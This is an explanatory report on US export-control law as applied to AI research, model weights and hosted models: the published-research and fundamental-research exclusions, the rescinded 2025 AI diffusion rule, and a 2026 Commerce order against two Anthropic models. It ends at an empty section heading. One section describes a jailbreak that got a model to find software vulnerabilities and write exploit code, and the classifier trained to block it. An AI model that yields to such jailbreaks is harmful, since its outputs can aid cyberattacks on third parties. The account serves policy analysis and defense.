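# US export controls and the published-research exemption for AI research and model weights

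## What do US export rules cover, and when is research exempt?

US export controls are federal rules that can require a government license before goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. They can also apply within the United States. An engineer in an Ohio laboratory who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague may count as exporting it to the colleague's home country. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), at 15 CFR parts 730–774, cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. A separate State Department regime covers weapons.

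The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly don't cover open science. Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software, and § 734.8 excludes the results of "fundamental research" that researchers intend to publish. People often call the pair an exemption for published research. They matter to AI because much of the field's output is papers, code and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture they are enough to make a working copy. Both provisions have limits, and a research group can lose the second by signing a contract that restricts publication.

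BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law in August 2018 as part of a defense authorization act, as BIS notes in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The act authorizes the President to regulate exports and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, which keeps the list of controlled items, requires licenses and investigates violations, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

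### The order of questions

An exporter first asks whether the item or activity is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If neither is, the exporter has no further obligations under these rules. Part 734, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, covers every item in the United States, every US-origin item anywhere in the world, and certain foreign-made items that contain American content or were made using American technology. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and BIS defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. BIS then excludes printed books, patents, what a university teaches in a catalog course, published information and software, the results of fundamental research, and a few others.

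An item that is subject to the export rules must then be classified. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E001, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology; a D in that place would mean software. Exporters classify their own items and bear the risk of mistakes, though BIS must provide a classification to anyone who asks for one. An item that fits no entry is labeled EAR99. BIS associates that label with low-technology consumer goods, but it also applies to sophisticated products for which BIS has never written an entry.

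The last step is to determine whether the export needs a license, which depends on the item's destination, recipient and use. The exporter checks the ECCN against a chart of countries and then reviews ten general prohibitions, which BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2017) covers one by one. Even EAR99 technology can require a license if the export involves an organization on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign parties it considers a threat. But BIS says that only "a relatively small percentage" of exports subject to the EAR need a license application.

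An exclusion and a license exception both let a transfer go ahead without a license, but they apply at different steps of the analysis. An exclusion applies at the first step, by placing technology outside the EAR. That technology has no ECCN to look up and no conditions to satisfy, and the recipient's nationality doesn't matter for EAR purposes. A license exception applies at the last step, when the transaction is subject to the EAR and would normally need a license. Part 740 then authorizes the transaction if the exporter meets stated conditions. Sections 734.7 and 734.8 are exclusions, so "exemption" is a slightly misleading name for them.

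### What counts as published

As of August 2026, unclassified technology or software counts as published under § 734.7 once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* include subscriptions available to anyone who wants to buy them, libraries open to the public, unlimited distribution at a generally accessible conference, and posting on publicly accessible internet sites. A paywall therefore doesn't prevent material from counting as published if anyone can pay for access. BIS explained in the preamble to *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that gave both exclusions most of their present wording, that copyright protection is not one of the restrictions it meant.

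An upload can therefore change a file's legal status. Some commenters on the draft 2016 rule objected to this. One called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for the file to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the provision and confirmed that technology or software published as § 734.7 describes is not subject to the EAR. It also agreed with a commenter that the definition does not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and left that to other laws.

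A manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" counts as published under these rules when its author submits it with the intention of making it public if it is accepted. The recipient may be a co-author, editor or journal reviewer in the United States or abroad, a researcher conducting fundamental research, or the organizer of an open conference. Without this clause, sending a draft to a referee in Beijing could be an export. The exclusion still applies if the work is rejected, because the test is what the author intended at the time of submission.

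The rules are stricter for encryption software. Software under ECCN 5D002 remains subject to the EAR even after publication, unless its source code (the version programmers write and read) meets further criteria in § 742.15(b). If it does, neither the source code nor the matching object code (the compiled version a computer runs) is subject to the EAR. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk is, unless it meets those criteria. Posting such code on a website that people abroad can reach is an export unless the person who posts it takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfer.

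BIS added a second carve-out in 2020, for files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. Those files stay subject to the EAR even when someone posts them online. The two carve-outs show that BIS can withdraw the exclusion from particular kinds of published code by naming them, but neither covers AI models. BIS amended part 734 again in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS's summary of that rule lists changes on chips and data centers and the formal end of an earlier AI rule, but no changes to the treatment of published material or research.

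### Fundamental research

Section 734.8 covers research before it is published. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly within the research community, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". Technology or software that arises during such research, or results from it, is outside the EAR as long as the researchers intend to publish it. Draft results and unfinished code qualify, as does the finished paper.

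The 2015 draft of the research exemption covered only "technology", not software. Thirty-two commenters objected, some arguing that researchers can write up a finding in a programming language as well as in English. BIS put software back, which was an important change for computer science. It refused to do the same for commodities, so a prototype chip from an open project remains subject to the EAR even if every paper about it is exempt.

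Whether research counts as fundamental depends on freedom to publish, not on where the work is done. BIS still presumes that university research is fundamental, but anyone can rebut the presumption by showing that the project fails the definition. Company laboratories can do fundamental research too. But once a researcher, institution or company decides to hold technology or software back as restricted or proprietary, that material becomes subject to the EAR.

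Universities most often get into trouble over contracts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) tells its staff that the exclusion holds only if they have accepted no limits on publication or access. This rules out projects where a sponsor must approve publication or where the research team is restricted by citizenship. A sponsor may still review a paper solely to make sure it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or solely to protect patent rights, if that patent review delays publication only temporarily.

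A similar test applies to government-funded research. Federal funding alone does not remove the exemption, and neither does a contract clause reminding researchers that export laws exist or that the government may classify their work. If the funding comes with specific controls, such as a right to withhold permission to publish or a ban on foreign participants, the results qualify only when the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. When the restrictions on a piece of fundamental research expire or the sponsor lifts them, its results qualify again.

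Section 734.8 covers a project's results but not all of its inputs, a limit researchers easily forget. If a chipmaker lends a university controlled design data for an open project, the university may publish its own findings freely, but the design data remain subject to the EAR. Six commenters told BIS that an early version of this limit arbitrarily narrowed fundamental research. The agency shortened the wording but kept the substance. Inputs that the supplier intends to publish are an exception, because giving them to researchers engaged in fundamental research already counts as publication under § 734.7. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, adds that the exclusion does not cover controlled equipment, research conducted outside the United States, or collaborations with parties on government blacklists.

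### The 1985 directive

The policy behind § 734.8 goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a 1985 presidential directive on federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. If national security required control over information from that research, the government was to classify it, meaning formally declare it secret. Otherwise, the government was to place no restriction on the conduct or reporting of the research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and companies negotiating research agreements, reproduces both passages.

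Universities have sometimes read NSDD-189 as a promise that the government will either classify research or leave it alone. One commenter made that argument about government-funded work in 2016, and BIS called it incorrect because the agency has authority under the EAR to control unclassified technology for national security, foreign policy or other reasons. BIS seems to be right, because the directive itself makes an exception for statutes. A researcher who can cite the text of § 734.8 therefore has a stronger case than one who can cite only NSDD-189.

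The regulation is also broader than the directive in that it applies regardless of who funded the research or where it took place. BIS shortened the 1985 definition by dropping its references to "basic" and "applied" research, reasoning that they never changed the outcome. It also added mathematics at the suggestion of one of its advisory committees.

### Exports that never leave the country

Under the regulation, § 734.13, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export". The statute, ECRA, also includes such a release in its definition of an export, which CustomsMobile's *§ 4801. Definitions* reproduces.

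A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected individual, such as a refugee or someone granted asylum. Students and researchers on temporary visas are foreign persons, however long they have lived in the country. Foreign governments and companies not organized to do business in the United States are also foreign persons.

The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013 and are still on the agency's website, give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. A transfer to that person is a transfer to the UK, even while they are visiting Germany or the United States. The same applies to an Indian citizen who becomes a British citizen and keeps Indian citizenship. Birthplace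 is irrelevant. If someone's status is uncertain, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person is more strongly connected to. Commenters complained in 2016 that permanent residency in a foreign country can be hard to establish, and BIS agreed that the concern had merit but deferred the issue.

A release happens when inspection of an item, or a spoken or written exchange, reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. A brief look at a machine is not necessarily a release, because it may not reveal either one. BIS wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release either. That statement became more important in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its hosted models.

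The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, although sending it abroad is still an ordinary export. BIS has explained the distinction only by saying that it treats source code as technology for this purpose. The likely reason is that people can read source code to learn how a program works, but can mostly only run object code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, points out that an engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, and that the regulation still exempts object code.

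Not every foreign researcher needs a license. According to the BIS FAQs, an employer or university has to apply for one when three conditions are met: it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a license, and no license exception is available. The EAR do not regulate hiring. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* tells staff that most of the university's research involves no deemed export, because the information is either uncontrolled or excluded.

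### One student, four situations

A Chinese citizen who is studying for a doctorate in machine learning at a US university on a student visa, and who has no permanent residency outside China, is a foreign person under US export rules. Any release of technology to that student counts as an export to China.

Suppose first that the student co-writes a paper for arXiv, a public preprint server. While the work is under way, § 734.8 exempts the results and code, provided that nobody on the project has accepted restrictions on publishing them. Once the paper is on arXiv, it counts as published under § 734.7 because anyone can read the site. Neither stage requires an EAR license, even if a co-author is in Shanghai. Any encryption software in the code release would need a separate check.

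In the second year the student joins a project sponsored by a company whose contract lets it veto publication. Because the researchers are not free to publish the results, the results no longer qualify under § 734.8 and are now subject to the EAR. That does not necessarily mean they require a license. The university has to classify what the project produces. If the technology is EAR99, the university can normally share it with the student; if it falls under an ECCN that requires a license for China, the university needs authorization first. The student's other affiliations can also affect whether a license is required. According to the BIS FAQs, a foreign national on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List needs a license to receive any technology subject to the EAR, because BIS regards a transfer to an employee as a transfer to the employer. This requirement does not apply to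 a person who has left the organization, but it could apply to a doctoral student on leave from a job at a listed Chinese institute.

The company then gives the student controlled technology for designing or making chips. This is the clearest deemed export of the four, and it may well need a license. The openness of the student's other work does not exempt the chip data, because they are an input to that work. The university or the company has to find the ECCN of the technology, which can differ from that of the chip, and check whether sending that technology to China would need a license. The November 2026 rule restored license requirements for advanced computing items going to China and other countries in three restricted groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But a license requirement for a chip does not determine whether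 know-how about it also needs a license, and the wording of the particular control decides whether it covers releases inside the United States. Running experiments on the chips is a separate question, because using a machine does not necessarily reveal how to build it. If the student had learned the same technology in a university's catalog course, the EAR would not apply to that instruction.

Finally, the company hands the student a copy of the weights of a model it has not released. Neither exclusion applies, because the weights are not public and the company has chosen to keep them proprietary, which takes them out of § 734.8 even if they began as research. Giving them to the student is a release, and so a deemed export, if the law treats weights as technology, but not if it treats them as more like object code. Even then, the student would be exporting them by carrying a copy to China.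 The Harvard Law Review essay describes access to weights as "probably a technology release", and BIS used a technology code, ECCN 4E091, for its January 2025 entry on the weights of certain advanced models.

BIS never enforced that entry and formally rescinded the rule behind it in November 2026. The company would now need a license only if another ECCN covers the weights, if the student's ties or intended use require one, or if BIS notifies the company that it needs one. Otherwise, the weights are EAR99, and the company could probably give them to the student without a license, even though they remain subject to the EAR.

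## How did the January 2025 AI diffusion rule treat open weights, and what became of it?

BIS published the AI diffusion rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, but it did not restrict open weights. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the controls on weights never took practical effect. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

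### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), deals mostly with chips. Its new entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns during training, and operations as the mathematical steps training requires.

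BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, but training the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards developers build into their products. And because weights are files, one theft could put copies anywhere in the world.

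BIS used the 10²⁶ threshold as a proxy for capability, because performance tends to rise with the amount of computation used in training, and developers set that amount before they start. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared. BIS saw no point in controlling smaller models, because companies already stored them around the world and foreign suppliers offered equivalents. Government experts expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

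Developers had to count the operations used in fine-tuning and other later training as well as the main training run, but not those used to collect and curate data. If more than ten percent of the operations went into training on unpublished synthetic data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the operations used to train it also counted. A company therefore couldn't easily stay under the threshold by using a large closed model to generate training data for a smaller one.

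The license requirement applied to every destination, but License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) let exporters send controlled weights without a license to organizations headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, all close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Those organizations could store the weights in any country except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, if the facility met set security standards. India, Israel and Poland were not on the list, and applications to send weights to companies based there faced a presumption of denial. BIS justified this by the damage that even one diversion could do.

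The rule was more lenient about releases inside the United States. Its license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of organizations headquartered in the listed places, so an American AI company could show its weights to a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff. A visiting doctoral student probably would not have qualified.

A new paragraph, § 734.9(l), also brought foreign-made weights under the EAR if they met the 4E091 threshold and came from a facility whose advanced chips or servers were subject to the EAR. A French company that trained such a model in Paris on those chips would have needed a US license to send the closed weights to a Brazilian customer, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on uncontrolled hardware would not have removed the license requirement. BIS also warned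 cloud providers that training a 4E091 model for a company based outside the listed places was a red flag, and that they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

The rule imposed what BIS called "no new restrictions" on using hosted models through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. BIS wanted people abroad to be able to use the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. Whether using a hosted model can itself be an export became a practical question only with the Anthropic order of June 2026.

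### How the entry left open weights out

Note 1 to the entry excluded any weights that were "published" as § 734.7(a) defines the term. This had no legal effect, because published material was already outside the EAR. To control open weights, BIS would have had to amend § 734.7, as it had done for certain encryption software and files for making guns.

BIS gave policy reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better algorithms that they kept secret. BIS also saw benefits in openness, which could let small research groups study model safety and defenses against cyberattacks, governments assess the risks for themselves, and small companies build products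 such as translation tools.

The first two reasons described the state of the field in January 2025, and either could stop being true. BIS therefore concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and that it was "not today" imposing controls. It cited a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration and said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

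Note 2 extended the exclusion to closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. Matching the published model meant being as capable on a combination of widely used benchmarks, and the estimate of operations had to assume the most efficient public training methods. BIS added that the number of operations should not fall as algorithms improved.

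As a result, the threshold could rise but not fall. Each time someone published a stronger model, more closed models could fall outside the control. The note did not require the published model to be American, so a Chinese company could have loosened US controls on American closed models by releasing strong weights. The threshold was hard to measure because no single benchmark score settles which open model is the most advanced, and estimating the cost of reproducing one takes judgment. Exporters could rely on any available BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or they could ask BIS to classify the model.

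A closed model built by further training an open one also stayed outside 4E091 unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the Note 2 figure, whichever was higher. BIS's preamble gives the fixed number as 2 × 10²⁵, but the binding text of the entry gives 2.5 × 10²⁵. The preamble's figure is probably an error, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶.

### A worked example

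BIS included a way to estimate the number of operations used in training. A simple layer with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one piece of data (N multiplications and N additions), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, D is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

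Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

If the developer kept the model closed, and no published model was strong enough to raise the threshold, 4E091 would have covered its weights. The developer could have sent them to a British company's secure data center under License Exception AIA, but sending them to an Indian company would have required a license, which BIS would have reviewed under a presumption of denial. The rule placed no new restriction on customers in either country using the model through an API. Training on 33 trillion tokens would have kept total compute just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, but fine-tuning on one trillion more would have pushed it over.

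If the developer posted the weights for anyone to download and share, they were published and outside the EAR, so nobody needed a license under these rules to send them anywhere, including China. Another company could then have trained the model on at least 8.3 trillion more tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and kept the result closed without bringing it under 4E091. Note 1 exempted weights only once they were published, although § 734.8 might have exempted unreleased weights that came from fundamental research.

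Suppose that the developer kept its model closed and a rival published a more capable one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The new threshold depended on how many operations the best public methods would need to match the rival's model, not on how many the rival had used. If the rival had trained about as efficiently as those methods allowed, the threshold rose to about 2 × 10²⁶ and the closed model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, dropped out of 4E091. But if those methods could match the rival's model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold rose only to that level and the closed model stayed controlled.

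Even in the favorable case, the closed model would have remained subject to the EAR, unlike the openly posted one.

### Are weights with a restrictive license "published"?

A developer can call a model open even if its weights don't meet the definition of "published" in § 734.7. Many open-weight releases come with license terms, and some require users to fill out a form before downloading. BIS did not have model licenses in mind when it required that published material carry no restrictions on "further dissemination".

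License terms that limit use are easier to assess. A license that bans surveillance or makes large companies pay restricts what people do with the weights but doesn't stop them from sharing them. Weights under such a license probably count as published if anyone can get them.

Limits on redistribution are harder to assess. A license that lets anyone download the weights but forbids them to give copies to others is, read literally, a restriction on further dissemination. But copyright does not count as such a restriction, even though someone who buys a copyrighted journal has no general right to copy it. The developer could argue that its license restricts copying no more than copyright would. That argument seems reasonable while the original download stays open to everyone, but it is much weaker if the license bars people in certain countries from receiving copies, because then part of the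 public has no permitted way to obtain the weights. A developer who added such a clause out of caution about export controls could lose the exclusion, even though the weights would have qualified for it without the clause.

A gated download that approves everyone who fills in a form resembles a subscription that anyone can buy, which counts as publication under § 734.7. If the developer reviews applicants and rejects some because of their employer, nationality or research plans, the weights go only to a selected group and are probably unpublished, even if hundreds of laboratories have copies. A leak by one of those laboratories would not clearly change this, because the definition does not address unauthorized posting.

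These distinctions remain relevant after 4E091, because § 734.7 still determines whether weights are subject to the EAR at all. A developer's claim to the exclusion is strongest when anyone can download the weights and share copies freely.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the diffusion rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The instruction came from Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS issued three guidance documents on advanced chips with the announcement. One covered chips used to train AI models, but none put a new control on weights.

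A press release could not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, and Commerce was slow to remove it by regulation. In its spring 2025 agenda, Commerce referred to rescinding "portions" of the rule and issuing a more streamlined one. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", on February 26, 2026. Before then, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked Congress's audit office whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

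GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in decision B-337935. It found that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finished rescinding it. The planned rescission was not yet final, so there was no rescission for Congress to review. But the order not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone the rule covered, and Commerce had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments. GAO concluded that the order was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so Commerce had to submit it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it could take effect.

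Commerce had argued that the press release only opened a rulemaking process and told the public how the agency would use its enforcement discretion. It relied on a federal appeals court's test for when an agency's action is final. GAO replied that courts use that test to decide when a private party can sue, and that it doesn't limit what Congress may review. GAO also distinguished cases in which an agency had changed its enforcement priorities without changing people's legal duties, since Commerce had suspended the duties for everyone. It was hard for Commerce to present the order as an internal matter because it had said that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

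The decision did not direct Commerce to start enforcing the rule, but it exposed the legal risk to exporters, whom the law firm Pillsbury described as left to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". A company that sent weights covered by 4E091 abroad in early 2026 without a license or a license exception was breaking a regulation still on the books, and was relying for protection on a press release that, in GAO's view, had never properly taken effect.

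BIS ended the uncertainty with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS stated that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced" and rescinded its worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes." Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed. Some of the diffusion rule survives, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on foreign-made advanced chips. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

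### What governs unpublished weights now

With 4E091 gone, the number of operations used to train a model no longer triggers a license requirement for its weights. Closed American weights that fit no other entry are EAR99, so developers can send them to most foreign customers without a license, subject to the usual checks on destination, recipient and use. The paragraph on foreign-made weights applied only to items in 4E091, so BIS can no longer use it to control models that foreign companies train abroad with controlled chips.

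The November rule focuses on computing power instead. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 units each, a rating high enough to put a chip in the top controlled category in January 2025. A data center also needs a license if it begins providing such service later. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

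This affects open models indirectly. No one needs a license for a Chinese company to download published American weights, but BIS aims the new control at computing power for "training or running" advanced models. If the company rents enough capacity abroad to run those weights on a large scale, the data center may need a license for its chips.

BIS can also still restrict individual companies by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for a named transaction even if no general rule requires one. Such a letter could subject the developer of a closed model to much of the control that 4E091 would have imposed, without a published threshold or a comment period.

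## Does using a hosted model count as an export?

Using a hosted model probably doesn't count as an export under the current rules, although the Commerce Department treated it as one for eighteen days in June 2026. When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to a model on a server in Virginia, the prompt and the answer cross the border, but the weights stay in Virginia. Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models this way. The department withdrew the order before a court could rule on whether it had that power.

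### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable generally available with strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few organizations for defensive cybersecurity work.

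At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two of its models. The letter required an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

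Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, but only for Mythos. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give that model to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On June 30, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" for both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026). Access returned on July 1. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

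### The dispute over the danger

The government acted after learning of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had gotten Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described this as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, as relayed in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Lutnick's letter gave a broader concern, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

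Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It doubted that any provider could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also objected to the procedure, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts.

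Anthropic's further testing supported its position. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. The classifier blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

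Commerce has not published an analysis that outsiders could compare with these results. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers at that center tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

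### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can send privately and without seeking public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and they often precede public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Anthropic letter was far broader, because it applied to every foreign person.

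One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, 15 CFR § 744.22, allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. These categories do not include, for example, a hospital in France. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

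Commerce could answer that Anthropic didn't know who its users were, so a Chinese intelligence officer could have posed as a customer from anywhere. That would be a much better reason to demand identity checks than to cut off Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company could identify. Lutnick exempted those engineers for Mythos two weeks later.

The other ground was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA that authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. It suits a worldwide order better because it isn't tied to military intelligence in named countries. But on June 18, four Members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process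 that they said § 4817(b)(2)(B) required before Commerce identified the models as emerging technology.

Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters don't need sign-offs from other departments, as license applications do. That may be correct for a letter under § 744.22, but it doesn't explain why Commerce could skip a process that Congress required for the other power.

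Neither provision clearly establishes that using a hosted model is an export. Section 744.22 lets BIS require a license for exports, reexports and transfers of items subject to the EAR, but it doesn't turn other activities into exports. Commerce therefore still had to show that the models were controlled items and that using them was a transfer. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the legal definition, technology also has to be necessary for some other item, and Lutnick did not say which one.

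### Does answering a prompt release anything?

The weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them "the actual technology item itself". An Indian engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weight files may well receive a release of technology. But a control on weights alone would not affect an Indian customer who asks Fable to summarize a contract, because the customer never receives the weights.

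To cover that customer, Commerce had to treat access to the running model as an export. Its own 2016 rule is an obstacle. *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*, written by the law firm Hughes Hubbard for its clients, explains that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not necessarily a release under the rule. A Fable user sees text but cannot inspect the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order calls treating this exchange as a release "a considerable stretch".

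BIS had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026. An advisory opinion is only an agency's interpretation of its rules, and BIS could change it. But a court would probably ask why BIS had done so in a private letter to one company while leaving the old advice up for everyone else.

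The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, the strongest sign that Congress sees a gap in the law. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities Commerce can regulate under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines the term as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different physical location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That definition would fit hosted models well. A Canadian in Toronto and a Canadian in Boston would both be accessing a model in Virginia remotely, and Commerce wouldn't have to show that either had learned anything about its weights.

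Most of the Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if existing law already covered remote access, and the bill's supporters seem to agree that existing law doesn't. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill as a way to close a "dangerous loophole", citing advanced chips in the cloud as an example. The Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in August 2026. Commerce could reply that a bill passed by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and courts do tend to give unpassed bills little weight. The bill matters mainly because its premise matches what BIS had been telling companies since 2009. Even in its November 2026 rule on remote computing, BIS relied on licensing the chips that go into data centers.

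### Copying a model through its answers

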